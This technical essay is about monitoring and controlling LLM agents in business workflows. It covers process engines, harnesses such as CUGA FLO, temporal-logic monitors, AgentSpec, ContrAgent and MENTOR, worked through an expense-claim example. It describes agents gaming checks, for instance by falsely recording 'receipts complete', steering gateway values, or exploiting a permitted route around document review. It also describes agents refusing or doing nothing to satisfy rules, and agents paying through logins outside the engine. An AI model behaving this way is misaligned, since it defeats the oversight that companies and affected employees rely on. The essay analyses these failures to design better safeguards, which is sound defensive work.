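Some designs give the agent the diagram instead of using an engine. *Beyond Generalist LLMs* (2026) describes a system that converts BPMN workflows into agents, and calls reliable execution of such workflows an open challenge. An agent directed by an engine does not need to know the diagram, but a model that reads the diagram as instructions can misread it or skip a step.

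In SemTalk, a modeller can assign an agent to any task where reasoning helps and leave the rest of the process as it was. Fillies and colleagues let the modeller set the agent's prompt, its language model and the tools it may use. The agent reads its inputs from a shared record of the run and writes its results back to it. Gateways then evaluate fixed expressions over that record without using a language model. The engine can also pause at set points so that a person can step in.

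In SemTalk, a modeller can also offer a whole business process to agents as a tool. An agent can call the tool without being told whether it is a single action or a process with many steps and people in it. The agent decides whether to start the process, but the steps then run in their modelled order. If the company offered "Pay claim" as a tool, the arrows in the expense diagram would no longer ensure that approval comes first, so the payment process would have to check for approval itself.

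### An agent as the chooser in an ad-hoc subprocess

BPMN also has a construct for work without a fixed order, the ad-hoc subprocess. It is drawn as a box of tasks with a tilde at the bottom. Whoever performs the tasks decides which comes next and how often to repeat each one. OMG's example is writing a book chapter, where people research, write, edit and make graphics as they see fit. The modeller can add a few arrows, for example to require that people generate graphics before including them in the text. After each task, the engine checks a completion condition and ends the subprocess if the condition holds.

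OMG writes that a human performer usually selects the next task. An agent could make that choice instead. If Agent 7 doubts a receipt, a box called "Investigate claim" might let it ask the employee, call the hotel, compare the calendar or consult the manager until it has recorded a finding. Payment is not in the box, so the agent cannot choose it there. In practice, an engine may not support this, because OMG allows engines to ignore ad-hoc processes and still conform to the standard.

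### CUGA FLO, a harness around an existing workflow

A third arrangement leaves the company's process engine in place and puts a layer of agents, or harness, around it. Fournier and Limonad (2026), in *A Process Harness for Uplifting Legacy Workflows to Agentic BPM*, present an example from IBM called CUGA FLO. They object that ordinary engines can do only what the designer encoded, so an unforeseen case causes an error or has to be handled by a person. In CUGA FLO, the engine still runs the process, but at chosen points it pauses, sends the harness the process model and the state and history of the run, waits for a recommendation, and carries it out.

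A company can switch on three levels of autonomy separately. Task agents do the work inside tasks. Decision agents choose the path at gateways, after a tool has evaluated the gateway's formal condition. A flow agent reasons at "hooks", which are arrows the designer has selected. Its seven possible actions are to continue, skip the next step, jump to any remaining task, swap two steps, stop the process, remove a step, or add one. Every agent works under a policy in a plain text file that managers can read and edit.

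A separate list states which of the seven actions the flow agent may use in a given process. The harness checks this list after the language model finishes reasoning and replaces a prohibited action with a default, such as "continue", so the model's reasoning cannot override the list.

Fournier and Limonad demonstrate the system with two runs of a small loan workflow that has three tasks: check credit, give loan and send rejection. Applicant 23 gets a credit score of 0.6625, passes the threshold of 0.6 and receives the loan. Applicant 4321 scores 0.82 and also passes, but a policy attached to the approval path puts that applicant under a regulatory restriction, so the flow agent redirects the run to the rejection task. The evaluation consists of these two runs, with no error rates or comparison with an ordinary workflow. They used a minimal engine that they expect companies to replace in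 production, so the runs also do not show the harness around an actual legacy system.

The example is also too simple to show what the language model adds, because one more condition in the diagram, "if the applicant is 4321, reject", would have had the same effect. Fournier and Limonad answer that a new condition requires a new release of the process, while an edited policy takes effect at once, even in runs already under way. That would help in an emergency, but companies have release procedures partly to prevent hasty changes to who gets a loan.

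The settings have three weaknesses. The gateway's formal condition is a score above 0.6, and only the policy text raises the threshold to 0.75 for loans over 50,000. A loan of 60,000 with a score of 0.7 would be approved under the formula but rejected under the text, so the result depends on whether the decision agent applies the text correctly. A DMN table with the score and the loan amount as inputs would decide such cases without a language model. The list of actions prohibits skipping the next step but permits jumping to any remaining task, which can have the same effect. Finally, "continue" is not always a safe default. If the list had prohibited jumps, an attempt to redirect applicant 4321 would have turned into "continue", and the run would have gone on towards the loan.

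### What the engine guarantees

If the engine works correctly, a process model guarantees the order of the tasks, the path for any given set of recorded values, and which person, program or agent the engine calls at each task. A persuasive email to Agent 7 cannot make the engine start "Pay claim", because the engine starts that task only when a token arrives on the arrow leading to it.

This assumes the engine is the only route to the company's systems. If Agent 7 has a login for the payment system while it checks documents, it can pay Lena during that task, and the engine will still show the claim as under review.

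The process model does not guarantee anything about what the agent does inside its task. Agent 7 might record "receipts complete" without opening the attachments. Rule 3 would then match, the engine would pay, and the log would show every step in the right order. An agent that supplies the values at a gateway also has a lot of control over the route. In the loan workflow, the credit check policy forbids the agent to approve or reject anyone, but on an ordinary loan a score of 0.61 leads to approval and 0.60 to rejection. Fournier and Limonad acknowledge that the harness cannot directly control whether an agent's reasoning follows its policy.

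Bad values can also stop a run of a model that passed the soundness check. In BPMN, an exclusive gateway raises an error if none of its conditions holds and it has no default path, so an agent that writes "yes, mostly" in a yes-or-no field can halt the claim. An engineer can prevent this by checking the agent's output before the token moves on.

How much the engine settles depends on where the agent sits:

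| Position of the agent | The engine settles | The agent settles |
|---|---|---|
| Performer of one task | When the task starts, and what follows from the recorded results | How to do the task, and which results to record |
| Chooser in an ad-hoc subprocess | Which tasks are available, and when the box closes | Which available task comes next, and how often |
| CUGA FLO with all three levels on | That the run follows the current diagram, and which interventions are possible | Task results, paths at gateways, and jumps or changes to the diagram at hooks |

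Fournier and Limonad claim that their engine makes non-conforming execution "physically impossible". This is true of the diagram as modified by the flow agent, but not of the original diagram, which does not allow applicant 4321's move from the approval path to the rejection task. When a flow agent adds or removes a step, the engine recompiles the model and continues, but the paper describes no new check for soundness.

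### When exceptions multiply

The usual objection to process models is that real work has too many exceptions to draw. Fournier and Limonad observe that a few frequent variants make up most automated cases, while people handle many rare ones outside the system. Adding the rare variants to the diagram soon makes it unreadable. If five investigative steps may each happen at most once, in any order, and the investigator may stop at any point, there are 326 possible sequences. Investigating a doubtful hotel bill could easily require more than five steps.

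Some exceptions need only one extra symbol in BPMN. An employee may withdraw a claim at any stage. A single event subprocess can wait for the withdrawal throughout the run and interrupt whatever is going on, so the modeller doesn't have to add a branch after every task. A timer on the edge of a task can alert a manager on the tenth day while the task continues. This lets the company act on a delayed claim before it breaks the ten-day rule, whereas the ontology could only report the violation afterwards.

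Modellers don't need to draw sequences for work with no usual order. An ad-hoc subprocess with five tasks allows all 326 sequences without repeated tasks, as well as those with repeats. CMMN (Case Management Model and Notation), which OMG published in 2014, extends the idea to whole cases. A case has a file of documents and data, a set of tasks, and optional tasks that a case worker can add when they seem useful. Conditions called sentries control when a task becomes available. In a disputed claim, for example, "Record decision" might become available only once the file contains a receipt or a statement from the manager.

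This answers the objection but gives up some of the control that made process models attractive. Inside the case, the engine no longer determines what comes next, so the company depends on the agent's judgement and on whatever sentries people have written. The company loses less control if it keeps the two styles apart, with fixed arrows from approval to payment and a case for the dispute. An agent might then call the same hotel six times about one receipt, but it could not release the money.

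## Specifying limits instead of steps

A process diagram often makes a company specify much more than it cares about. Suppose the company wants only to ensure that a handler and a manager never both decide the same claim. In a language such as BPMN, the modeller has to add a choice between the two, settle when that choice happens, and write mutually exclusive conditions for it. *DECLARE* (Pesic, Schonenberg and van der Aalst, 2007) argues that this over-specifies a simple requirement, and proposes writing down constraints and permitting everything that doesn't break one. In its system, a model that lists activities without any constraints can already run, and people may do those activities in any order and as often as they like. That freedom suits work that varies from case to case, such as Agent 7's investigation of a doubtful receipt.

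### Declare

The Declare language consists of templates, which are rules with blanks for the names of activities. A modeller picks a template from a list and draws it as a line between two boxes, and the software keeps the logical formula out of sight. Di Ciccio and Montali (2022), in *Declarative Process Specifications*, trace the core templates to a catalogue of patterns that engineers used when verifying other kinds of systems. Some of them would fit the expense process:

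| Template | Meaning for a claim |
|---|---|
| Precedence(approve, pay) | Payment happens only after an approval |
| Response(approve, pay) | Every approval leads to a payment at some later point |
| AtMostOne(pay) | The company pays no more than once |
| NotCoExistence(approve, deny) | No claim is both approved and denied |
| ChainResponse(pay, notify) | The very next event after a payment is a notice to the employee |

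A constraint can be mandatory or optional. The software prevents users from permanently violating a mandatory constraint. It warns users before they violate an optional one and lets them decide whether to go ahead. Optional constraints therefore allow reasonable exceptions that typed actions prevent.

The 2007 version could not express the company's rule against self-approval, because its constraints referred to activities and not to the people performing them. Pesic and colleagues left that kind of rule, along with deadlines, to future work.

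### Formulas over a finite trace

Behind each template is a formula in linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds operators for time to "and", "or" and "not". Amir Pnueli brought it into computer science in 1977 to reason about programs, and its traces never end. An expense claim does end, so Declare now uses a version for finite traces, LTLf. A formula is true or false at each event in a trace, and the trace satisfies the formula if it is true at the first event. The main operators are:

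```
X φ      there is a next event, and φ holds there
F φ      φ holds now or at some later event
G φ      φ holds now and at every later event
O φ      φ holds now or held at some earlier event
φ U ψ    ψ holds now or later, and φ holds at every event until then
φ W ψ    either φ U ψ, or φ holds to the end of the trace
```

At the last event, X φ is false whatever φ is, because there is no next event. A run that stops right after a payment therefore violates ChainResponse(pay, notify).

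The formulas for precedence and response are short:

```
Precedence(approve, pay):   G(pay → O approve)
Response(approve, pay):     G(approve → F pay)
```

Precedence can also take the form ¬pay W approve, meaning no payment until an approval, and none at all if no approval comes. Three traces show how the formulas work:

1. *Submit, approve, pay.* The only payment is the third event, and an approval comes before it, so precedence holds. The only approval is the second event, and a payment comes after it, so response holds.
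2. *Submit, pay, approve.* Only a submission comes before the payment, so the trace violates precedence. No payment follows the approval, so it violates response too. The earlier payment does not count.
3. *Submit.* The trace contains neither a payment nor an approval, so the "if" part of each formula is never true, and both formulas hold.

Logicians call the third result vacuous satisfaction. Di Ciccio and Montali recommend recording an "activation" for each constraint, the event that makes it apply. An auditor can then distinguish claims that followed a rule from those to which it never applied.

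### From a formula to a monitor

Software can translate any LTLf formula into a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed set of states that changes state as it reads each event. It accepts a trace if it ends in an accepting state. The two formulas give these automata:

```
Precedence(approve, pay)
  no approval yet (accepting):   approve → approved;  pay → violated
  approved (accepting):          stays here
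  violated (not accepting):      stays here

Response(approve, pay)
  nothing due (accepting):       approve → payment due
  payment due (not accepting):   pay → nothing due
```

Any event not listed leaves the state unchanged. To turn an automaton into a monitor, the software looks at which states the run can still reach. If all of them are accepting, the run has satisfied the rule for good. If none is, it has violated the rule for good. Otherwise the rule is still open, and the current state determines whether the run would pass if it ended now. For a normal claim the monitor reports:

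| Latest event | Precedence | Response |
|---|---|---|
| submit | open, would pass | open, would pass |
| approve | satisfied | open, would fail |
| pay | satisfied | open, would pass |
| end of run | satisfied | satisfied |

A monitor can stop a payment that comes too early by testing the proposed event and blocking it if the automaton would enter "violated". It cannot block an agent's failure to pay in the same way, because no single event breaks the response rule. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026), whose rule language for agents draws on Declare, therefore checks rules containing "eventually" only after the run ends. The automaton also tracks events but not elapsed time, so it cannot distinguish a payment that is an hour overdue from one that is a year overdue.

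Software can monitor several rules together by combining their automata into a single automaton, each of whose states is a combination of the original automata's states. This combined automaton can become very large. Pesic and colleagues reported poor performance on models with many constraints, which users also found hard to understand. They advised using an ordinary workflow system for the structured parts of a process.

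### DCR graphs

Dynamic Condition Response (DCR) graphs are the other prominent declarative language. Thomas Hildebrandt and Raghava Rao Mukkamala introduced them in 2010, and Danish public authorities have since used them for casework. A DCR graph records three facts about each event: whether it has happened, whether it is pending (someone still has to do it), and whether it is currently included in the process. Five relations connect the events:

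| Relation | Effect | Expense example |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | B cannot happen until A has happened | "Approve" is a condition for "pay" |
| Response | When A happens, B becomes pending | "Approve" makes "pay" pending |
| Exclude | When A happens, B leaves the process | "Withdraw" removes "pay" |
| Include | When A happens, B enters or returns | "Resubmit" brings "pay" back |
| Milestone | B cannot happen while A is pending | A pending "send receipt" blocks "pay" |

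Conditions and milestones count only while they are themselves included. The run may end when no included event is pending.

Suppose Agent 7 approves Lena's claim, and she withdraws it before the company pays. The graph drops "pay", so the company no longer has to pay. Under Declare's response rule, the company would still have to pay the withdrawn claim unless someone had rewritten the formula as "pay or withdraw".

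If Lena resubmits the claim for a higher amount, the excluded activity "pay" is included again. The graph still records the old approval, so the agent could pay before anyone approves the new amount. The modeller can prevent this by having "resubmit" make "approve" pending and by making "approve" a milestone for "pay".

### Late payment and other violations

A temporal formula only sorts traces into those that satisfy it and those that don't. Norms also have to cover what happens after somebody breaks one, because the work goes on. *Autonomy in Business Process Execution* (Calvanese, De Giacomo and colleagues) classes Declare with BPMN as an operational language, meaning one that specifies the behaviour needed to reach a business goal. It calls for a separate specification of agents' obligations, permissions and prohibitions, and suggests that Declare could supply part of it if someone added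 those notions.

Guido Governatori and Shazia Sadiq had already worked on such a language in the 2000s, to check business processes against contracts and regulations. It combines deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, with defeasible logic, in which one rule can override another. In simplified notation, the company's rules on payment might be:

```
r1:  approved(c)      ⇒  Obliged(pay c by day 30)
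                         ⊗ Obliged(pay c with interest by day 45)
r2:  unapproved(c)    ⇒  Forbidden(pay c)
r3:  stranded(c)      ⇒  Permitted(pay c)
r3 > r2
```

The symbol ⊗ means "failing that". If someone approves Lena's €300 claim on 1 March, the company has until 31 March to pay it. If it misses that date, it has violated this first obligation and takes on a second one, to pay the €300 with interest by 15 April. Paying the €300 and the interest on 10 April repairs the violation, but paying only the €300 does not.

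A modeller could put the same dates into one temporal formula that requires the company to pay by day 30, or to pay with interest by day 45. The formula would accept the same payments, but paying late would comply as fully as paying on time. An agent told to conserve cash could then pay everyone late, with interest, and still comply. With ⊗, late payment remains a violation even after the company has made up for it.

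Temporal logic can partly do this. Di Ciccio and Montali mention "metaconstraints", which are constraints about whether other constraints have failed, so a modeller could require interest once the 30-day rule can no longer be met. The trace would also need an event marking each deadline.

Rules r2 and r3 deal with exceptions. If Lena is stranded abroad without money and nobody has approved her claim, r2 forbids the payment and r3 permits it. Classical logic treats this as a contradiction, but the last line gives r3 priority, so the company may pay. A modeller could instead write the exception into the precedence formula, as "approved or stranded", but would then have to edit the formula for every later exception. With priorities, the company adds a rule and ranks it. Doing this for a whole regulation still takes considerable expert work.

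### Enforcing rules on language-model agents

According to *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, temporal logic has become the dominant specification language in research on verifying language-model agents. An earlier system, AgentSpec, uses a simpler form. In Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, each rule has a trigger, a check and an enforcement. A rule for the expense process could look like this:

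```
rule @approval_before_payment
trigger PayClaim
check   !has_approval
enforce stop
end
```

When the agent proposes a call to PayClaim, the software intercepts the call before it runs. It evaluates the check, a small function an engineer wrote, and ends the task if there is no approval. A rule can instead ask the user, run another action, or send the model back to reconsider. Rules can also fire after a change in the environment or when the agent reports that it has finished.

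Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on a coding agent that they gave risky instructions in 25 categories. The agent tried to run 422 programs, and AgentSpec's rules flagged 333. In two categories they flagged nothing, because the agent's programs didn't contain the bug that the instructions asked for. In the other 23, they flagged 91%. Wang and colleagues then reviewed the flagged programs as a user would and let 58 through as harmless. With an agent controlling a robot, the rules cut completed hazardous tasks to zero in all ten categories, while the share of safe tasks it completed fell from 58.62% to 54.26%. These are good results, but the researchers wrote the rules by hand from descriptions of the risks they were testing, so the tests are little evidence of how well the rules handle dangers that nobody foresaw.

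*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) presents ContrAgent, which enforces LTLf formulas over an agent's whole run. Each contract pairs a guarantee, which the agent must keep, with an assumption about its environment. For example, the agent must keep refunds within the authorised limit, assuming that the policy service supplies valid authorisations. ContrAgent checks each proposed call against the contracts and rejects any that would permanently violate a guarantee. It deletes the rejected call from the trace and returns a message naming the contract and, where possible, the step the agent should take first. It monitors each contract separately, which avoids building one enormous automaton.

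Xiao and colleagues tried it on SOPBench, a set of customer-service tasks in seven domains. The written procedure permits some of the tasks and forbids others. The agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model:

| Safeguard | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 32% |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
| Second model judging each call | 24% | 98% |
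| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

ContrAgent's advantage over prompting grew with the length of the procedure. On tasks with ten or more constraints, the prompted agent completed only 18% of permitted tasks. The test favoured ContrAgent, because its contracts came from the benchmark's own structured constraints and not from ordinary prose. Two of the three researchers also belong to Sponsio Labs, whose software ContrAgent was developed from. With a weaker model, ContrAgent still blocked 98% of forbidden tasks, but completion of permitted ones fell to 68%, because a monitor can prevent harm without making the agent more capable.

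### The agent that does nothing

If Agent 7 never opens Lena's claim, the trace is just "submit", which satisfies every rule in the Declare table. Pesic and colleagues met the same problem in their example of a hotel that must charge every guest who checks out, because a guest who leaves without checking out need not pay. They accepted this as a real-life exception. Westergaard and Maggi (2011) warned in *Declare* that users who model only disallowed behaviour get less help choosing actions that lead to the result they want.

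Experiments with language models show the same effect. Elkoussy and Perez required that every file, function or number in an agent's answer appear in its tools' output. A refusal contains none of these, so it meets the rule. When they told Gemma 4 31B to answer only from evidence or refuse, the share of its answers that met the rule rose from 1.6% to 13.1%, but only 3.4% of its answers both met the rule and were correct. In the SOPBench test, an agent that refused every request would have blocked every forbidden task.

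Stopping an agent partway through a job can also do damage. If a monitor halts Agent 7 after it has marked a claim as paid but before it has sent the money, Lena loses €300 and the records are wrong. Elkoussy and Perez point out this danger for any procedure with irreversible steps. On their synthetic tasks, blocking a bad call with a warning, but letting it through if the agent insisted, improved compliance in five of seven models. A stricter version, which ended the run after repeated violations, did worse than both the warning and no enforcement for four of the seven.

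To rule out an agent that does nothing, the specification can require some action. Declare has existence constraints for this, such as AtLeastOne(pay), but for claims it is better to use a response rule that requires every submission to lead to an approval or a denial. An agent that leaves a submission undecided then fails when the run ends.

*MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) turns such duties into guidance during the run. Its example is a business travel manual that requires an agent to check the distance before booking and forbids flights under 500 km. Without supervision, agents often invented an urgent reason for flying business class or never booked anything. An agent could obey both rules by checking the distance and stopping, so *MENTOR* adds a formula requiring a successful booking. Until the agent makes one, the booking is an "open duty". While a duty is open, the software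 rejects the agent's "done" call and suggests a call that would make progress. It also works out in advance which calls would make compliance impossible. It tracks each route separately, so a distance check for Chicago does not permit a booking to Montreal. If an agent handles several expense claims in one run, they must also be tracked separately, or approving Omar's claim would satisfy the precedence rule for paying Lena's.

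Anand and colleagues counted a task as a success only if the agent got it right in all five attempts. With GPT-5.4 mini, the success rate rose from 62% to 77% in one domain and from 21% to 40% in another. Claude Haiku 4.5 improved only from 23% to 26% in the harder domain, which is within the margin of error. Llama 3.1, an older open model, went from 0% to 76% on a set of banking tasks. With other safeguards that blocked calls without suggesting a next step, agents often repeated the blocked call.

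Duties have limits as well. Some can't be fulfilled, such as booking a seat on a full train, so MENTOR stops refusing "done" after a set number of calls. ContrAgent's assumptions offer a cleaner solution, since a duty to pay could apply only when the payment system is working, but someone has to foresee the failure. An agent can also fulfil a duty with as little work as possible. If every claim needs a decision, Agent 7 can deny them all. The company could require it to open the receipts before denying a claim, record a reason, and have someone check that reason. Each requirement closes one loophole but makes the specification more like the step-by-step procedure it was meant to replace.

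### When sensible rules conflict

The more duties a company adds, the more easily they collide. Consider four rules that different departments might plausibly write:

```
Precedence(audit, approve)    no approval without an earlier audit
Response(approve, pay)        every approval leads to a payment
Response(pay, audit)          every payment leads to an audit
AtMostOne(audit)              nobody audits the same claim twice
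```

An approved claim needs one audit before the approval and another after the payment, but the last rule forbids the second audit. The agent therefore cannot approve a claim without breaking a rule. If the company also requires a decision on every claim, the agent can comply only by denying them all.

Software can find this before anyone deploys the agent. A basic consistency check combines the automata and looks for a trace that satisfies every rule. That check passes here because "submit, deny" is such a trace. Di Ciccio and Montali describe a further check for dead activities, which no compliant run can contain. The software adds the constraint AtLeastOne(approve) and repeats the consistency check. No trace now satisfies every constraint, so approval is dead. Pesic and colleagues built both checks into their system, which also reports a smallest set of constraints that causes the error.

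A consistent set of rules may even require the agent to do nothing. Suppose the agent must log every email it sends and email the auditor about every log entry. Each email then requires a log entry, which requires another email, so the sequence can't end in a finite run. The rules are consistent only because an agent can satisfy both by sending no email and writing no log entry. The dead-activity check also detects this problem.

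Checking the rules once in advance is particularly important if the software later monitors them one at a time. After an audit and an approval, each of the four rules on its own is still satisfied or open, but no continuation can satisfy all four. Separate monitors would let the agent pay and would report a problem only when it tried to start the second audit.

When a check finds a conflict, the company still has to change one of the rules or rank them, as it ranked r3 above r2. The checks can also pass rules that an agent can follow only if other participants cooperate. Suppose one rule requires a decision on every claim and another forbids a decision before Lena has sent her receipt. The two are consistent because some trace in which she sends it satisfies both, but if she never does, Agent 7 cannot comply with both. To rule that out, the company would have to check whether the agent can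 act in a way that satisfies both rules whatever Lena does.

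## Giving agents goals within a normative frame

Whether Agent 7 can decide every claim and still wait for Lena's receipt depends on what it controls, what she controls, and what she is trying to achieve. Process models record little of this, since they mostly leave out goals. An agent that plans its own steps needs a goal, unlike a program that follows fixed steps. Calvanese and colleagues therefore argued in a 2025 workshop paper that companies should give agents explicit goals and explicit norms that limit how the agents may pursue them.

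### Goal models

Requirements engineers began formalising goals in the early 1990s. In KAOS, a method that van Lamsweerde describes in *Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering* (2001), an "achieve" goal requires something to become true eventually, and a "maintain" goal requires it to stay true. Analysts ask how the system could meet a goal and split it into subgoals until they can assign each one to a single agent, which may be a person, a device or a program. A subgoal assigned to the new software becomes a requirement, while one assigned to any other agent becomes an assumption that the software cannot enforce.

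In the expense process, the goal "employees get back what they spend on company business" might split into subgoals such as "the software pays approved claims" and "the employee marks the trip truthfully". The second subgoal is an assumption. Van Lamsweerde warns that first drafts of goals and assumptions are often too ideal, so analysts look for "obstacles", conditions that would defeat them. An obvious obstacle here is that the employee marks the trip falsely. The analyst could try to prevent this, reduce its effects, or have someone else mark trips.

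*Agent-Based Tactics for Goal-Oriented Requirements Elaboration* (Letier and van Lamsweerde, 2002) identifies five reasons an agent may be unable to do what a goal demands. The goal may depend on something the agent cannot observe, require it to control something it cannot, or depend on future events. Outside conditions may make the goal impossible. Or the goal may have no time limit, so the agent can put it off forever without failing. In one example, an autopilot should enable reverse thrust when the plane is moving on the runway, but it cannot observe that directly. Engineers can have it respond to a wheel sensor instead, on the assumption that the wheels turn exactly when the plane is moving on the runway. The assumption fails if the plane aquaplanes. The trip-type field on an expense form is a similar substitute for the trip itself.

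*Interaction-Oriented Software Engineering* (2012) criticises KAOS for having a single tree of goals and not recording whose goals they are. The i* framework starts from the people and systems that hold the goals. Yu's *Towards Modelling and Reasoning Support for Early-Phase Requirements Engineering* (1997) gives the example of a meeting organiser who hands the scheduling to a program. The organiser depends on the program for a goal, an agreed date, and does not care how the program finds one. The program depends on the organiser for a task, entering a range of dates by a set procedure. Each is vulnerable if the other fails to deliver. The organiser keeps the job of making sure that the important participants will come.

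A company that deploys an agent can likewise delegate either a goal or a procedure. Tropos, a method for building agent software, developed from i*. *Multi-Object Reasoning with Constrained Goal Models* (2016) describes a formal version of Tropos that uses temporal logic. A goal language based on i* has been part of an international telecommunications standard since 2008, according to the University of Toronto.

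Practitioners have found parts of these languages difficult. *Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering and Enterprise Architecture* (Engelsman and Wieringa, 2012) combined ideas from KAOS, i*, Tropos and two business standards into one language. Engelsman trained six enterprise architects at a Dutch government agency to use it. They had no trouble with plain goals and subgoals, but they often misunderstood "requirement", which meant a goal that a single component must achieve. They used it for business aims such as making better use of marketing techniques. This confusion matters for AI agents because whoever specifies an agent has to separate what the agent can bring about from the goals of the company as a whole.

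### Normative and operational frames

In their 2026 manifesto, Calvanese and colleagues distinguish a normative frame from an operational one, such as a BPMN diagram. An agent with an operational frame looks for a strategy that achieves the objective, while an agent with a normative frame must choose one that stays within what is allowed.

In an example from Calvanese and colleagues, a normative statement requires an agent to reject any student assignment submitted after the deadline. An operational frame could add that the agent must look up the student's name and ID, record them in a database, and email the student about the rejection. They suggest replacing these three steps with a prohibition on deleting a rejected assignment without informing the student. The agent can then choose whether to send the email before or after updating the database.

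The prohibition leaves out more than the order of the steps. An agent that rejects the assignment, never deletes it and tells nobody also complies, and so does one that never records anything. To get the intended result, the university would have to add duties to inform the student by some date and to keep a record. Two duties and a prohibition still leave the agent more freedom than three fixed steps, but the gain is smaller than the example suggests.

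A frame can apply to one agent, to a group, or to a whole process. Calvanese and colleagues mention overall spending limits, which a company can turn into local ones. If ten agents book travel and the company may spend €50,000 a month, an agent that sees only its own bookings cannot tell when the company reaches the limit. Giving each agent €5,000 a month solves this, but a busy agent can then run out while others have money left. Local frames also improve security, since an agent with access only to what its work requires can do less damage if an attacker manipulates it.

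### Agents, goals and strategies

De Giacomo and colleagues give a mathematical model of goals and the agents that pursue them. In this model, an agentic process consists of a process specification, a set of agents, and a goal for each agent. The specification and each goal are sets of infinite traces, so a finished claim stays at "end" forever.

At each step, every agent chooses from its own actions, and an "environment" determines everything else. In the expense process, the traveller chooses how to mark the claim, and the handler and the manager choose their decisions. The environment determines whether the documents are good or poor at each submission. It must also follow the process specification whatever the agents do, which makes it partly a process engine. Agents in this model can therefore choose only among the routes that the process rules allow.

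In the temporal notation used for Declare, where F means "now or later" and G means "now and always", the goals are:

```
Traveller:  F approved
Handler:    G(assess ∧ good → F approved)
            ∧ G(assess ∧ ¬good → F (denied ∨ submitted))
Manager:    F (approved ∨ denied)
```

The traveller wants approval. The handler wants to approve well-documented claims and deny the others or have them resubmitted. De Giacomo and colleagues let the manager decide either way, because they trust managers to decide better using informal knowledge.

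A strategy is a rule that gives an agent's next action for every possible history so far. Once every agent and the environment has a strategy, there is exactly one resulting trace. An agent's strategies can be compared across everything the others might do:

```
σ wins:                   the agent reaches its goal whatever the environment
                          does within the specification, and whatever the
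                          other agents do within the strategies it expects
σ dominates σ′:           σ reaches the goal in every case where σ′ does
σ strictly dominates σ′:  σ dominates σ′, but σ′ does not dominate σ
σ is best-effort:         no available strategy strictly dominates σ
```

Suppose Lena's documents are poor, the handler denies all such claims, and the manager may approve or refuse them. No strategy is certain to win. Marking the claim as internal can still succeed, but marking it as customer-facing cannot, so only the internal route is best-effort.

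A theorem in *LTLf Best-Effort Synthesis in Nondeterministic Planning Domains* (2023) guarantees that a best-effort strategy always exists, even when no winning strategy does. If a winning strategy exists, the best-effort strategies are exactly the winning ones. *LTLf Adaptive Synthesis for Multi-Tier Goals in Nondeterministic Domains* (2025) adds that if other people's actions during the run put the agent in a position to guarantee the goal, a best-effort strategy will then achieve it. Best effort is still a weak guarantee, because when the goal is impossible, every strategy counts as best-effort.

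### The expense process in three settings

De Giacomo and colleagues apply these definitions to three ways of organising the decisions. Their results for the traveller are:

| Setting | What happens elsewhere | Good documents | Poor documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central control | A controller chooses everyone's strategy | Mark as customer-facing | Mark as internal |
| Explicit assumptions | The handler returns poor claims, and the manager denies everything | Mark as customer-facing | Mark as customer-facing and resubmit |
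| Implicit assumptions | Everyone else also does their best for their own goal | Mark as customer-facing | Mark as internal |

Under central control, one strategy for the whole group satisfies all three goals. The handler approves well-documented claims, and the manager approves every claim that arrives by the internal route. The controller cannot leave a badly documented claim with the handler indefinitely. Approving it would violate the handler's goal, denying it would violate the traveller's, and sending it back helps only if the documents improve. If they never do, every winning plan eventually sends the claim to the manager. The controller could also mark all claims as internal. The handler's goal would then hold vacuously, as Declare constraints can, because the handler would never see a claim.

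When assumptions are explicit, each agent chooses its strategy based on stated expectations about the others. If the manager denies everything, the internal route never leads to approval, and De Giacomo and colleagues conclude that the traveller can guarantee approval only by always choosing the customer-facing route. This guarantee also requires the assumption that the documents will be good on some later attempt. Nothing in the specification makes them improve, and if they stay poor, the traveller and the handler pass the claim back and forth forever. Without that assumption, marking every claim as customer-facing is only a best effort.

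With implicit assumptions, nobody specifies what each agent should expect of the others. Each agent assumes that the others also choose best-effort strategies, and a program removes dominated strategies for every agent until no dominated strategies remain. This process has a single largest solution, which gives each agent the most freedom compatible with all agents using best-effort strategies. No such solution exists if agents must have winning strategies, because more freedom for one may leave less for another. De Giacomo and colleagues leave open how to divide that freedom fairly.

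In their solution, the traveller expects the handler to deny poor claims and so takes them to the manager. This does not quite follow from the goals as written, because returning a poor claim satisfies the handler's goal just as well as denying it. The traveller therefore can't rule out that the handler will return the claim and allow a second chance. Marking a poor claim as customer-facing is also best-effort, because it would succeed if the manager were going to refuse, the handler returned the claim, and the documents were better next time. The traveller is sure to avoid the handler only if the handler's goal is to deny poor claims outright.

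### Four checks

The mathematics supports four kinds of analysis, including realizability checking and synthesis. A realizability check determines whether a winning strategy exists. None exists for the two rules about Lena's receipt, because she may never send it. Synthesis constructs a winning strategy if there is one and a best-effort strategy otherwise.

Model checking tests whether every trace that the allowed strategies can produce has some further property. Suppose the company wants to check whether its centrally controlled process can ever approve a claim with poor documents. The traveller could submit poor documents and mark the claim as internal, and the manager could then approve it. A model checker would find this trace, so the company would learn about the route before anyone had used it.

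Guardrailing monitors a run and raises an alarm when no allowed strategy could explain what an agent has done. If the handler denies a well-documented claim, no strategy that achieves the handler's goal is consistent with the history. The monitor can then identify the denial as the move that caused the breach and the handler as the agent responsible. If the handler only delays, the monitor raises no alarm, because approval always remains possible. The handler's goal lacks a time limit, a problem Letier and van Lamsweerde warned about, and adding a deadline would fix it.

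### A permitted route around the document check

The traveller who sends badly documented claims to the manager follows every process rule. Marking a claim as internal is permitted, the manager has the authority to approve it, and the process ends normally. But the handler's job is to check documents, and the claims that most need checking never reach the handler. An AI agent that files expenses for Lena could do the same without any ill will, simply by pursuing the goal it was given and noticing which route works.

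The specification records whether the documents are good and how the traveller marked the claim, but not whether the traveller met a customer. A truthful mark and a false one therefore produce identical traces. This omission causes the problem, not the agents' independence, since the centrally controlled process uses the same route.

The guardrail does not help, and can make things worse. It allows the strategies that serve the agent's goal, so it tests whether the agent is pursuing that goal competently. With the explicit assumptions above, every allowed strategy marks claims as customer-facing, so the guardrail would flag an employee who truthfully marked an internal trip as internal. In De Giacomo and colleagues' solution for implicit assumptions, it would also flag an employee who truthfully marked a badly documented customer trip as customer-facing.

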